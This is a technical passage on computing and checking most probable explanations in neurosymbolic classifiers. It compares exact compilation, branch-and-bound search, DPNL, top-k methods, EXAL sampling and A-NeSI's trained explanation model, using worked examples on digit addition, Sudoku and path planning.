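Exact methods suit long addition. Given a column's output digit and incoming carry, only ten digit pairs fit. A program can work from right to left and keep only the most probable way of reaching each carry. For two fifteen-digit numbers, it compares about 300 digit pairs, although around 10¹⁵ worlds may be consistent with the sum. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* reports that exact circuits use the carries in this way and scale efficiently with the number of digits. A-NeSI's explanation model can therefore be compared with the exact most likely world, even on its longest sums.

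Sudoku is much harder to compile, because every cell shares constraints with many others. When van Krieken and colleagues compiled its rules with the software PySDD, the 4×4 puzzle took almost no time, but the 9×9 puzzle had not finished compiling after four hours. According to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?*, 6×6 grids are too hard to compile into the type of circuit that PySDD builds, and need the best compilers for a less restricted type, such as d4. No existing compiler can handle 9×9 grids yet. The number of valid grids rises from 288 for 4×4 to about 28 million for 6×6 and 6.67 × 10²¹ for 9×9.

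The same paper proposes APRICOT, which compresses circuits to approximate the total probability. The compressed circuits do not directly give a most likely world, because they can contain negative numbers that cancel out in sums, so replacing the sums with maxima would not work. An accurate total also doesn't show that a circuit can identify individual worlds, since some of the compressed 9×9 circuits estimated the number of valid grids well but were poor at telling valid grids from invalid ones.

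### An encoding error

Many compilers accept only yes/no variables, so symbols with more values must be translated into them. ProbLog's *Semantics of Rules with Probabilities* shows how to replace a many-way choice with independent yes/no facts. Each fact gets the probability of choosing its option given that no earlier option was chosen. For a choice between red, green and blue with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the fact for red has probability 0.4 and the fact for green has 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. Blue is chosen if both facts are false.

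| Fact for red | Fact for green | Colour | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | red | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| true | false | red | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| false | true | green | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| false | false | blue | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |

Adding up the rows still gives red its correct probability of 0.4. But a search for the most probable row returns green or blue, because the fact for green splits red's probability between two rows, even though that fact has no effect once the program has chosen red.

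Shterionov and colleagues identified this problem in 2015. Bellodi and colleagues explain that the translation can represent one value by several combinations of yes/no variables, so the most probable combination need not belong to the most probable value. This happens in the table. The solution is to use one yes/no variable for each option and add the constraint that exactly one of them is true. PITA then multiplies by an option's probability if its variable is true and leaves the product unchanged if it is false. Each colour now has a single combination, and the three probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

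The error can be large for digits. If a perception network gives each of the ten values a probability of 0.1, then under the old translation the best combination for the last value has probability 0.1, while the best combination for the first value has probability 0.1 / 9, or about 0.011. The search would therefore favour the last value ninefold only because of its position in the list. Tests of the classifier's accuracy might not reveal this, since the output probabilities would be correct.

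Smoothing can even expose the error. An unsmoothed circuit that branches on the red fact first would skip the irrelevant green fact and return 0.4 for red, which happens to be right. Whoever builds the explainer therefore has to check both the translation and the smoothing, which is easy to do by comparing the results with enumeration on a small example.

### Solver-style search

A solver can search for a world without compiling the rules. Many solvers build on DPLL, a 1962 algorithm that assigns values one at a time, works out which other values follow and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. To find the most likely world, a solver can also multiply the probabilities of the values chosen so far by the highest probability of each remaining symbol. This product is an upper bound on the probability of any world with those chosen values.

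In the example with digits from 0 to 2, digit A has probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and digit B has 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35. For the sum 2, the solver first sets A to 0. B must then be 2, which gives a world with probability 0.14. If A is 1 or 2, the bound is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which is below 0.14, so the solver can discard both cases without assigning B. It finds the most likely world after constructing only one of the three candidates.

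This method is known as branch and bound. *The Sum-Product Theorem* (2016) relates it to weighted MAX-SAT, the problem of maximizing the total weight of the logical conditions satisfied. Taking logarithms of the probabilities turns the search for a most likely world into a weighted MAX-SAT problem, for which solvers already exist. In a 9×9 Sudoku, such a solver has to find only one best grid, so it can succeed where compilation fails, particularly if the perception network gives one digit a high probability in most cells.

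Early versions of ProbLog also discarded partial explanations. Mantadelis, Oliveira and Coimbra (2015), in *Most Probable Explanation for MetaProbLog and its application in Heart Sound Segmentation*, explain that ProbLog could skip much of the search because each added fact can only lower an explanation's probability. ProbLog2 supported more kinds of programs but collected all explanations before choosing one. Negation makes early pruning harder because the program has to show that every way of deriving the negated statement fails.

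*Most Probable Explanation in Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* presents three methods for finding the most likely world in a logic language designed for combinatorial problems, two of which use solvers for that language. They consistently outperformed existing methods on programs whose rules depend on one another in a loop through negation.

### DPNL and exact probabilities

Systems such as DeepProbLog record all the ways to derive an output and then compile this record, but the record itself can become too large. DPNL, which Valentin and colleagues introduced in October 2026, avoids building this record by assigning one symbol at a time. After each step, a routine called an oracle checks whether the values assigned so far guarantee the output, rule it out, or leave it undecided. In the road scene, "red light" guarantees "stop", so DPNL adds 0.9 without considering the pedestrian. If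 the light is not red, the output is still undecided, so DPNL considers the pedestrian, which adds another 0.06.

The simplest oracle runs the symbolic function on the values assigned so far and reports an open case if the function reads a value that is still missing. Designers can also write stronger oracles. The one for Sudoku rejects a grid as soon as a digit repeats in a row, column or block, which rules out every way of filling the remaining cells.

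A classifier trained with exact DPNL reached 83% accuracy on sums of two four-digit numbers and needed 6.1 seconds of reasoning per training example. DeepProbLog did not finish training even for three-digit numbers, and exact DPNL timed out for eight-digit numbers. In the leaf task, DPNL reached 81% in about 10 minutes, while DeepProbLog reached 43% in just over an hour.

An approximate version of DPNL can stop early and return guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability. It cut the reasoning time for four-digit sums to 0.27 seconds with almost the same accuracy. For eight-digit sums, its accuracy averaged 72%, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. On 9×9 Sudoku grids, where exact DPNL timed out, it classified 76% of the grids correctly, compared with 72% for a pretrained A-NeSI. These accuracies are for the outputs and do not show whether the worlds were correct.

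DPNL returns a probability or a pair of bounds, not a most likely world. One could adapt the search to find that world by replacing sums with maxima and filling in unassigned symbols with their most likely values whenever the oracle confirms the output, but Valentin and colleagues did not test such a version. If another method finds the world, DPNL's bounds can still give a range for its posterior share. In the road scene, if DPNL ends its search after examining the red light, it bounds the probability of "stop" between 0.9 and 1. The most likely world has probability 0.54, so its posterior share is between 0.54 and 0.60.

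### Top-k search

Top-k methods keep only the k most probable candidates. If the candidates are complete worlds and k is 2, the result includes the second-best explanation that Pearl wanted reported. In neurosymbolic training, however, the candidates are usually proofs. Scallop, a neurosymbolic programming system, keeps at most k proofs while it derives an output. DPLA*, an approximate version of DeepProbLog, uses A* search to explore the most promising partial proofs first.

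Filling in the symbols that the most probable proof leaves out with their most likely values gives a consistent world, but not necessarily the most likely one. Suppose A is true with probability 0.6, B and C are each true with probability 0.7, and the output holds if A is true or if B and C are both true. The most probable proof is A, at 0.6. Setting B and C to true as well gives a world with probability 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.294, which is the most likely world here. If B and C each had two equally likely values when A is true but only one possible value when A is false, filling them in would also require their conditional probabilities.

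Filling in can also fail when the symbols are independent. If A has probability 0.4 and B and C each have 0.6, the most probable proof is A, at 0.4 against 0.36 for B and C together. Filling in B and C as true gives a world with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144. The most likely world has A false and B and C true, with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216.

Discarding proofs at every step can even remove all the answers. Suppose the rules require "A or B" and "not A or C", with probabilities 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.05 for C. If k is 1, the method keeps A for the first condition and "not A" for the second, because "not A" has probability 0.1 and C only 0.05. These contradict each other, so no proof remains, even though some worlds satisfy both conditions. The most likely of these has A false, B true and C false. A larger k makes this failure less likely but requires more computation.

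In Valentin and colleagues' tests, top-k Scallop reached 83% accuracy on two-digit sums and 75% on three-digit sums, while DPLA* reached 89% and 84%. Both timed out on four-digit sums. In the leaf task, top-k Scallop was about as accurate as its exact version, at 77%, and took a tenth of the time. Verreet, De Smet and colleagues warn in *EXPLAIN, AGREE, LEARN* (2024) that training only on the best candidates can reinforce a network's errors.

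### Sampling consistent worlds

Verreet and colleagues' method, EXAL, instead draws a varied set of consistent worlds. Its EXPLAIN step is a randomised form of DPLL. It starts with no values assigned, fills in those that the rules force, and then picks another at random. It backtracks whenever it reaches a contradiction and continues until it has a complete, consistent world. To avoid drawing the same worlds repeatedly, EXPLAIN can lower the probability of repeating earlier choices.

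The AGREE step weights each sampled world by its probability under the belief, divided by the total probability of the sample. Suppose EXPLAIN draws two worlds for "stop", one with only a red light (0.36) and one with only a pedestrian (0.06). Their weights are 0.36 / 0.42 and 0.06 / 0.42, or about 0.86 and 0.14. The LEARN step then trains the perception network on the weighted worlds as if they were labels.

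EXAL trained much faster than A-NeSI, with similar accuracy on sums. For fifteen-digit numbers, it reached 73.3% accuracy in about 3.3 hours, while A-NeSI reached 75.9% in 33 hours. On 30×30 game maps, EXAL found 81% of the shortest paths, compared with 17% for plain A-NeSI and 68% for A-NeSI combined with another training method. Training on these maps took 84 minutes for EXAL and 44 hours for A-NeSI, but on different machines.

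Unlike DPNL, EXAL produces worlds, so it can return the sampled world with the largest weight as a candidate for the most likely one. This candidate is not guaranteed to be the most likely world. In the road scene, the sample above misses the world with both a red light and a pedestrian, which has weight 0.54.

Bounds that Verreet and colleagues prove can sometimes show that a sampled "stop" world is the most likely one. The total probability of the sampled "stop" worlds is a lower bound on the probability of "stop", and one minus the total probability of the sampled "go" worlds is an upper bound. If EXPLAIN draws the world with both causes, which has probability 0.54, and the only "go" world, which has probability 0.04, the bounds are 0.54 and 0.96. The unseen "stop" worlds then have a total probability of at most 0.42, so none of them can be more likely than the world with both causes.

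Such a proof is unlikely for large problems, because EXPLAIN draws worlds without regard to the belief. If there are 10¹⁵ ways to form a sum, a few hundred random draws will almost certainly miss the most likely one. This matters less for training, since Verreet and colleagues note that their sampler is unlikely to find the true costs of a game map, but that similar maps are enough to train the network. A user who wants to know why the classifier chose a path would need a search that takes the belief into account from the start.

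## Training a network to return likely worlds

Search and sampling start over for every question, whereas a network that has been trained for hours can then return likely worlds for any belief and output in a short and predictable time. A-NeSI's explanation model works this way, though its answers are only approximate. It receives the belief as an input, so it can favour probable worlds from the first symbol onwards, unlike EXAL's sampler.

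### Building a world one symbol at a time

A-NeSI adds the prediction model, written q(y | P), and the explanation model, written q(w | y, P), to the perception network. The explanation model estimates a world's posterior share. The letter q stands for a network's estimate and p for the exact value. Multiplying the two estimates gives a joint probability:

q(w, y | P) = q(y | P) × q(w | y, P)

Van Krieken and colleagues divide both models into steps. The explanation model gives probabilities for the first symbol, then for the second symbol given the value of the first, and so on:

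q(w | y, P) = q(w₁ | y, P) × q(w₂ | y, w₁, P) × … × q(wₖ | y, w₁, …, wₖ₋₁, P)

For the sum 13, the model might output 5 as the first digit. With this 5 as an additional input, it should give nearly all the probability to 8 for the second digit. Each step needs the earlier values because fixing the sum makes the digits dependent on each other.

The steps also keep the networks small. Two fifteen-digit numbers have 2 × 10¹⁵ − 1 possible sums, far too many for a network with one output per sum. Predicting the sum digit by digit takes only 152 outputs: two for the leading digit, which is always 0 or 1, and ten for each of the other fifteen. The explanation model has 30 steps with ten options each. Single digits are easier to learn than whole sums, since the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers.

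### Training data from the rules

The explanation model needs no images or labels. A program draws a random belief, draws a world from that belief, and applies the symbolic function to the world. In the example with digits from 0 to 2, it might draw the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for digit A and 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35 for digit B. It might then draw the world (0, 2) and compute the sum 2. The belief, the world and the sum form one training example.

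A program can generate any number of such examples, while real ones are scarce. In the addition experiments, each of MNIST's 60,000 training images appears in only one sum, which leaves 2,000 training sums for fifteen-digit numbers. The slowest step is running the symbolic function. For paths across 30×30 game maps, Dijkstra's algorithm took so long that van Krieken and colleagues used 20 samples per training step instead of the 200 they used for 12×12 maps.

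The random beliefs come from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. When its parameters are large and equal, nearly every list is close to uniform, but when they are small, the lists vary widely and one or two values usually get most of the probability. A-NeSI stores the last 2,500 beliefs that the perception network produced for real images and fits a Dirichlet distribution to them for each symbol. These fitted distributions form the prior, from which the program draws its training beliefs.

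Early in training, the perception network gives all digits about the same probability for every image. A prior fitted to these outputs without any penalty would produce almost the same uniform belief each time, and the two models would learn to ignore the belief. Van Krieken and colleagues therefore penalise large parameters in the prior, which keeps the beliefs varied. They found that the strength of this penalty was the most important setting apart from the learning rate.

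The perception network trains alongside the other two. Given a real pair of images and their sum, A-NeSI computes the belief, passes it to the prediction model, and adjusts the perception network so that the correct sum gets a higher estimated probability. Errors in the prediction model therefore distort the perception network's training. This step doesn't directly involve the explanation model, and A-NeSI also works without it. Van Krieken and colleagues call that version "prediction-only" and the version with all three networks "explainable".

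### Deriving the joint matching loss

The explainable version trains both models with a single loss function, the joint matching loss. Van Krieken and colleagues derived it from the theory of generative flow networks (GFlowNets). A GFlowNet builds an object step by step and learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to a given reward. In A-NeSI, the object consists of an output and a world, and the reward is their exact joint probability.

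GFlowNets can train with the trajectory balance loss, which compares the probability of building an object with its reward:

L = (log [ F × ∏P_F / (R × ∏P_B) ])²

The symbol ∏ stands for a product over all the steps. Each of the four terms has a simple value in A-NeSI.

| Term | Meaning | Value in A-NeSI |
|---|---|---|
| F | Total reward of all objects | 1, because the rewards are probabilities that add up to 1 |
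| ∏P_F | Probability of the steps that build the object | q(w, y \| P) |
| R | Reward of the finished object | p(w, y \| P) |
| ∏P_B | Probability of the same steps traced backwards from the finished object | 1, because the fixed order of the symbols allows only one sequence of steps |

The loss is therefore the squared difference between log q(w, y | P) and log p(w, y | P). It becomes simpler still because the rules are deterministic. A world w always gives the output c(w), so the joint probability of w and c(w) is just p(w | P), the product of the symbols' probabilities:

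L = (log q(w, c(w) | P) − log p(w | P))²

Both logarithms are cheap to compute. The exact probability of the output, which would require weighted model counting, does not appear in the formula.

Suppose the program draws the world (0, 2) from the belief above. The prediction model gives the sum 2 its correct probability of 0.335, but the explanation model gives (0, 2) a share of 0.70 instead of the true 0.42. The joint estimate is 0.335 × 0.70 = 0.2345, while the exact probability is 0.14. With natural logarithms, the difference is log(0.2345 / 0.14), or about 0.52, and the loss is about 0.27. Because the estimate is too high, training lowers it. If the estimated share were 0.30, the joint estimate would be about 0.10, and training would raise it.

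The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which here would be −log q(w, y | P). Minimizing it raises q for whatever world the program has drawn, so it would push the estimate of 0.2345 even higher. Cross-entropy also leads to the right probabilities in the long run, because samples of the other worlds push the estimate back down. But it needs many samples to correct an estimate that is too high, whereas the joint matching loss corrects it immediately. Van Krieken and colleagues chose the joint matching loss to keep the models from becoming overconfident in a single answer.

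The loss on a single sampled world can still be zero when the prediction model is wrong. If the model gave the sum 2 a probability of only 0.20, the same share of 0.70 would give a joint estimate of exactly 0.14 and a loss of zero. To match the probabilities of the other two worlds for this sum, 0.12 and 0.075, the explanation model would have to give them shares of 0.60 and 0.375, but these and 0.70 add up to more than 1, which is impossible. The loss can be zero for all three worlds only if the prediction model gives the sum a probability of at least 0.335, the total of their probabilities.

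If the loss is zero for every possible world, the estimates match the exact probabilities. These add up to 1, so no probability remains for worlds that break the rules, and the explanation model returns exact posterior shares. Real networks only approximate this, so they can assign some probability to worlds that break the rules.

The training worlds come from the belief, so outputs that are improbable under the belief rarely occur in training. The worlds the network returns for those outputs will probably be less accurate. The original trajectory balance method instead samples from the network being trained, which van Krieken and colleagues suggest doing when constraints are tight.

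### Searching for the most likely world

The explanation model gives a distribution over worlds, and a program still has to find the most likely one. Drawing a single world from the distribution is not enough, because even a perfect model would return (0, 2), the most likely world for the sum 2, only 42% of the time.

Choosing the most probable value at each step can also miss the most likely world. In the earlier example of conflicting answers, the consistent worlds (0, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3) have posterior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first symbol is 1 with probability 0.6, so a program that chooses 1 first returns a world with probability 0.3 instead of (0, 1).

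A-NeSI uses beam search, which keeps several partial worlds at each step. With a beam of two, the program would keep both values of the first symbol, extend each, and find (0, 1). For addition, van Krieken and colleagues used a beam of 600, which covers all pairs of single digits. In longer sums, the program has to discard some partial worlds from the third digit onwards, and it can lose the most likely world if the model underestimates the probability of that world's first few digits. This is less likely when the perception network is confident, because a few worlds then have most of the probability.

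### Removing impossible values

A-NeSI can use a symbolic pruner to prevent inconsistent worlds. Before each step, the pruner sets the probability of every value it can rule out to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum.

When the sum is 13, the first digit cannot be 0, 1, 2 or 3, because the second digit would then have to be greater than 9. If the explanation model gives these four values a total probability of 0.1, the pruner sets their probabilities to zero and divides the other six by 0.9. Once the model has chosen 5, the pruner leaves only 8 for the second digit. The pruner can also restrict the output. If the sum starts with a 1, its second digit cannot be 9, because two digits add up to at most 18.

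For longer numbers, van Krieken and colleagues derived a test that checks two inequalities for each digit. They proved that it rejects a value exactly when no choice of later digits can complete the sum, and the total computation it requires grows linearly with the number of digits. If two two-digit numbers add up to 135, for example, the first number cannot start with 0, 1 or 2, since 29 + 99 is only 128. If it starts with 3, its second digit must be at least 6, since 35 + 99 is only 134. The first number then determines the second by subtraction.

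Van Krieken and colleagues describe four ways to build a pruner.

| Method | What it guarantees | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Derive an exact test mathematically | Every remaining value can lead to a consistent world | Someone has to find and prove a new test for each problem |
| Ask a satisfiability solver whether a consistent completion exists | The same | The rules must be available as a logical formula, and each symbol requires solving NP-hard problems |
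| Check only local constraints | It removes only impossible values, but some remaining values may be dead ends | Low |
| Train a network to recognise dead ends | Nothing | As fast as the explanation model, but untested |

The path-planning system used local constraints, with a pruner that removed steps that left the map or returned to an earlier tile. These constraints ensure that the steps form a path, but not that it is the lowest-cost path. Dead ends under these constraints do not bias the model, because it can learn to avoid them.

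An exact pruner guarantees that every returned world gives the output in question, though another consistent world may be more probable and the output itself may be wrong. For rules without a known mathematical test, a user who needs this guarantee would have to use a solver.

### Results for addition

Van Krieken and colleagues tested A-NeSI on sums of numbers with 1, 2, 4 and 15 digits. They trained each version ten times and used the same settings for all lengths. The table gives the average percentage of correct sums for both prediction routes. The symbolic route applies the rules to the most likely world under the belief. The neural route uses beam search to find the prediction model's most probable output.

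| Version | Route | 1 digit | 2 digits | 4 digits | 15 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable | Symbolic | 97.37 | 96.04 | 92.11 | 76.84 |
| Explainable | Neural | 97.37 | 96.05 | 92.14 | 61.77 |
| Explainable, with pruner | Symbolic | 97.57 | 95.82 | 92.40 | 76.46 |
| Explainable, with pruner | Neural | 97.57 | 95.82 | 92.38 | 59.88 |
| Prediction-only | Symbolic | 97.66 | 95.96 | 92.56 | 75.90 |
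| Prediction-only | Neural | 97.66 | 95.95 | 92.48 | 54.66 |
| Prediction-only, no prior | Symbolic | 76.54 | 95.67 | 44.58 | 0.03 |
| Prediction-only, no prior | Neural | 76.54 | 95.28 | 40.76 | 0.00 |

Adding the explanation model did not reduce accuracy. With symbolic prediction at 15 digits, the explainable version was about one percentage point ahead of the prediction-only version, which is less than the typical variation between runs. With neural prediction it was seven points ahead, so the joint matching loss seems to have trained a better prediction model. The pruner made little difference to accuracy. Neither prediction method uses the explanation model's worlds, so the table does not measure their quality.

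With symbolic prediction, accuracy drops from 97% to 77% mostly because there are more images. An accuracy of 76.84% for 30 digits corresponds to about 99.1% per digit. Accuracy falls further with neural prediction because the prediction model also makes errors.

Without the prior, the models trained only on beliefs that the perception network produced for real images. Accuracy at 15 digits fell to almost zero. Accuracy at one digit averaged 76.54%, with a standard deviation of 27 points across runs. Van Krieken and colleagues removed the prior only from the prediction-only version, but the explanation model trains on the same synthetic beliefs and would probably perform worse without them too.

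A comparison with Embed2Sym also suggests that the synthetic data are important. Embed2Sym has a similar network for predicting sums but trains it only on the real examples. Its neural prediction was 84% accurate for two-digit numbers but less than 1% accurate for four-digit numbers, where A-NeSI reached 92%.

A-NeSI's time per prediction grew slightly less than linearly with the number of digits. DeepProbLog's grew about a hundredfold with each additional digit, because it computes exact probabilities without using the structure of addition. An exact method that does use this structure, such as the earlier column-by-column calculation, can find the most likely world quickly even for 15 digits. Addition therefore doesn't require an explanation model, although it is a convenient way to test one.

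### Sudoku, path planning and the limits of the approach

A trained explanation model would be more useful for problems such as 9×9 Sudoku, whose rules van Krieken and colleagues could not compile within four hours. But they used the prediction-only version for Sudoku and path planning, so they tested the explanation model only on addition.

For Sudoku, the prediction model was a single small network that took the beliefs about two cells and estimated the probability that their digits differ. It treated each pair separately, which is wrong because the pairs share cells. Van Krieken and colleagues still found this accurate enough to train the perception network, and the system classified 62% of 9×9 grids correctly, compared with about 51% for the other methods they tested. An explanation model could not treat the pairs separately, because it must choose 81 digits that fit together.

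Training would also be harder, because randomly drawn 9×9 grids are almost never valid. The prediction model could still learn from them, since random pairs of digits often differ, but an explanation model would have almost no valid grids to learn from. The order in which the explanation model should fill the cells is also unclear. Van Krieken and colleagues outline a version that could assign symbols in any order, but they did not test it.

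For path planning, the prediction model estimated the next step of the path from the current position and the beliefs about the tiles. Training it took 23 hours for 12×12 maps and 44 hours for 30×30 maps. A-NeSI found the lowest-cost path on 95% of the smaller maps but only 17% of the larger ones. Van Krieken and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the prediction model, which distorted the perception network's training. An explanation model for the larger maps would have to assign a cost to each of 900 tiles, whereas the longest sums had only 30 digits.

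They name three conditions that make the approach difficult:

- **Dependent symbols.** If the values of the symbols are strongly related, independent Dirichlet distributions do not produce realistic training beliefs. Van Krieken and colleagues suggest a more flexible prior, such as a deep generative model. Neurosymbolic diffusion models, a later design, drop the independence assumption itself.
- **Unstructured rules.** In addition, each digit of the sum depends on only a few symbols and a carry. A function without such regularities is harder for a network to learn.
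- **Problem size.** The prediction model already fell short at 15 digits, and van Krieken and colleagues expect larger problems to need larger networks and longer training.

### Later networks for most probable explanations

Since 2024, researchers at the University of Texas at Dallas have developed several other networks that search for most probable explanations, but in general probabilistic models, such as Bayesian networks, rather than in neurosymbolic classifiers. *Neural Network Approximators for Marginal MAP in Probabilistic Circuits* (Arya, Rahman and Gogate, 2024) introduced the first, which was trained to answer partial MAP questions. Users had to decide before training which variables would be evidence and which would be part of the answer.

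Arya, Rahman and Gogate (2024) removed this restriction in *A Neural Network Approach for Efficiently Answering Most Probable Explanation Queries*. Their network has two inputs for each yes/no variable, which encode whether it is true, false or unobserved. It returns a number between 0 and 1 for each unobserved variable, and rounding these numbers gives an explanation. To train the network, they put the unrounded numbers into the formula for the model's probability and adjust the network to make the result as large as possible, so they don't need a solver to supply correct answers. A penalty pushes the numbers towards 0 or 1.

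They also introduced two refinements, ITSELF and GUIDE. ITSELF continues to train the network on each new question, usually for up to 100 iterations, before returning an answer. GUIDE trains a teacher network intensively on a small batch of questions, then trains a student network on the best answers found so far.

Arya and colleagues compared these methods on 120 sets of questions about probabilistic circuits. A simple baseline replaces the sums in a circuit with maxima, which is only approximate here because the probability of one complete assignment can be a sum over several branches. The baseline still beat GUIDE on 71 of the 120 sets when the network answered in a single pass. With ITSELF, which adds computation for each question, GUIDE won on 108. The combination also beat a branch-and-bound solver with a 60-second limit on 11 of 16 sets of questions about large grid-shaped models.

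*SINE* (Arya, Rahman and Gogate, 2025) is meant to avoid this extra training by giving the network the model's structure and probabilities as well as the evidence. It also replaces simple rounding. Suppose exactly one of A and B must be true, and the network returns 0.6 for A and 0.55 for B. Rounding makes both true, which breaks the rule. SINE can instead list the assignments closest to the network's output, score each with the exact model, and return the best. In this example, the second closest assignment makes only A true, so a list of two contains a valid answer. SINE can also fix the values that the network predicts with high confidence and pass the uncertain ones to a solver.

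With both techniques, SINE beat max-product belief propagation, a standard approximate method, on 125 of 150 sets of questions about models with complex interactions, and lost on 15. On simpler models, whose variables interact only in pairs, it won on 14 of 20. It beat the same network with simple rounding on all 170 sets. An explanation model could use the list of close assignments in a similar way, since each candidate can be checked against the rules.

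Two later systems use a network to guide a search rather than to return an answer directly. *Learning to Condition* (Malhotra, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to estimate how likely each possible value of a variable is to belong to the best explanation, and how much fixing that value would speed up a solver. A program fixes the most promising values and leaves the rest to the solver.

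Malhotra and colleagues tested this on 14 models with 90 to 1,444 variables, using three time limits and fixing four proportions of the variables. In 165 of the 168 combinations, the solver found better explanations on average with the network's help than without it in the same time. A simple rule that fixed the most connected variables first helped in only 40. Fixing a variable to the wrong value can exclude the best explanation, and the solver cannot undo it. They therefore also use the network inside a branch-and-bound search, where it only affects what the search tries first. The search can still prove that its answer is the best if it has enough time to finish.

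*Learning to Guide Local Search for MPE Inference in Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Malhotra, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) presents BEACON, the most recent system, which improves a complete assignment one variable at a time. Ordinary local search makes the change that raises the probability most, so it often gets stuck at an assignment that no single change can improve. BEACON trains a network to predict which changes bring the assignment closer to a good solution, even if they lower the probability at first. It then chooses each change by combining this prediction with the immediate gain in probability.

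They prove that the network does not have to be very accurate. Call a variable wrong if it differs from the best explanation, and suppose each change reduces the number of wrong variables with probability α and otherwise adds at most one. The expected number of wrong variables then falls by at least 2α − 1 per change. If α is above one half, an assignment with h wrong variables therefore takes at most h / (2α − 1) changes on average to correct. With 20 wrong variables and α = 0.6, this is at most 100 changes. The proof assumes that α stays above one half throughout the search, which nobody can check for a new question without knowing the answer.

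In tests on 25 models with 351 to 6,400 variables, adding BEACON to ordinary local search gave better average results on 23 models after 4,000 steps. Compared with GLS+, a stronger method that penalises features of earlier solutions to avoid getting stuck, it was better on 24 models after 500 steps but on only 18 after 4,000. The advantage is therefore greatest in short searches. However, these comparisons count steps, and each step needs more computation with BEACON because a network scores every possible change.

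None of these later systems can replace A-NeSI's explanation model without changes. Each network learns to answer questions about one fixed probabilistic model, while a neurosymbolic classifier produces a new belief for every image, so the belief would have to become an input, as it is in A-NeSI. Strict rules are another obstacle, because an inconsistent world has probability zero, and the logarithm of zero is not a finite number that training can use. *Learning to Solve the Constrained Most Probable Explanation Task* comes closer to handling this. It trains a network to maximise one function while keeping a second from exceeding a given limit. If the second function counted broken rules and the limit were zero, only consistent worlds would qualify.

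## Checking a returned world

A user can check much of a returned world without knowing the true values of the symbols. Only the calibration check, near the end, needs labelled symbols.

### Consistency

The simplest check is to apply the symbolic function to the world and compare the result with the output. If the output is 13 and the world is (4, 8), the check fails, because 4 + 8 is 12. The check takes one run of the symbolic function, however long it took to find the world.

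A returned world can fail the check in normal use if the pruner is local or learned, but with an exact pruner, a failure means that the software has a bug. In path planning, for example, the returned tile costs may give another path a lower total cost than the predicted one. The check must also break ties as the classifier does, because tiles have only five possible costs and two paths can easily have the same total.

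Sometimes no world can pass the check. A-NeSI's prediction model for Sudoku predicts separately for each pair of cells whether they match. For three cells in a row, it could output that the first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first differs from the third. No grid fits this output, so the output itself is wrong, and asking for another world will not help.

When an output has several parts, one can also count how many of them a world reproduces. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) uses such a count to train a system that fills in the symbols over several steps. If the rules are too complex to compile, the system draws several candidate worlds and keeps the one that breaks the fewest constraints. A world that breaks a few constraints can be good enough for training, but it fails as an explanation because a user who adds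 up its digits gets a different sum from the predicted one.

### Optimality

A consistent world may not be the most likely one, and you can't tell whether it is by examining that world alone. In the example with digits from 0 to 2, a beam search might discard (0, 2), which has probability 0.14, and return (2, 0), which also adds up to 2 but has probability 0.12.

On small instances, a developer can find the most likely world by enumeration, then measure how often the explainer returns it and how much less probable the explainer's answer is when it does not. The instances should not be too small, because A-NeSI's beam has room for every pair of single digits, and a test on single-digit sums therefore cannot reveal errors caused by the beam dropping worlds. For longer sums, the column-by-column calculation gives the exact answer.

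For rules without a fast exact method, the alternative is to compare the returned world with the best one a search can find. Arya and colleagues compared their network for partial MAP questions with three fast approximate methods. They also started 100 iterations of hill climbing, a search that makes small random improvements, from the answers of all four.

If such a search finds a more probable consistent world, the returned world was not optimal. Finding none does not prove that it was optimal, because the search can miss better worlds. Suppose each step lowers one digit by 1 and raises the other by 1, which keeps the sum at 2. From (2, 0), the search can only reach (1, 1), whose probability is only 0.075, so it stops without finding the more probable (0, 2).

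Proving that a returned world is the most likely explanation requires checking every more probable world. The threshold method of Ledaguenel and colleagues can list these worlds. For (2, 0), the list contains only (0, 0) and (0, 2). Since (0, 2) also adds up to 2, (2, 0) is not the most likely explanation. For a thirty-digit world with a tiny probability, the list may be too long to compute.

### Posterior share and runners-up

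Even the most likely world can be a poor bet. The three worlds behind the sum 2 have these posterior shares:

| World | Probability | Posterior share |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 0.140 | 42% |
| (2, 0) | 0.120 | 36% |
| (1, 1) | 0.075 | 22% |

Under the model's probabilities, (0, 2) is therefore more likely wrong than right, even if the sum is correct. If the sum might also be wrong, the relevant figure is the world's unconditional probability, 0.14.

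The runners-up show which digits are uncertain. Here both differ from (0, 2) in both digits, so neither digit in the explanation is reliable. In a longer sum, the leading worlds might differ in only one column, and the other digits would then be much more reliable than the top world's share suggests.

The share depends on p(y | P), the total probability of the output, which may be too hard to compute. Adding up the probabilities of only the worlds that a search has found gives a lower bound on this total, as Verreet and colleagues point out, so the share looks too large. If a beam search finds only (0, 2) and (2, 0), the apparent share of (0, 2) is 0.14 / 0.26, or 54%, and the world now seems more likely right than wrong.

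A-NeSI provides two estimates of the share. One comes directly from the explanation model, and the other is the exact p(w | P) divided by the prediction model's estimate of p(y | P). If they differ, at least one of the models is wrong, but the models may both be wrong even if the estimates agree. In the earlier example, where the prediction model gave the sum 2 a probability of only 0.20 and the loss was still zero, both estimates are 0.70 instead of 0.42. Adding up the exact probabilities of the listed worlds shows the error, since (0, 2) and (2, 0) alone total 0.26, which is more than 0.20.

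### The route to the output

An explanation is faithful if it describes how the system reached its output. Whether a most likely world is a faithful explanation depends on how the system computed that output.

A-NeSI's symbolic route calculates the output from the world, so if a user corrects one of the world's digits, the rules determine how the output changes. If a classifier instead adds up the probabilities of all consistent worlds, the most likely world contributes only in proportion to its posterior probability.

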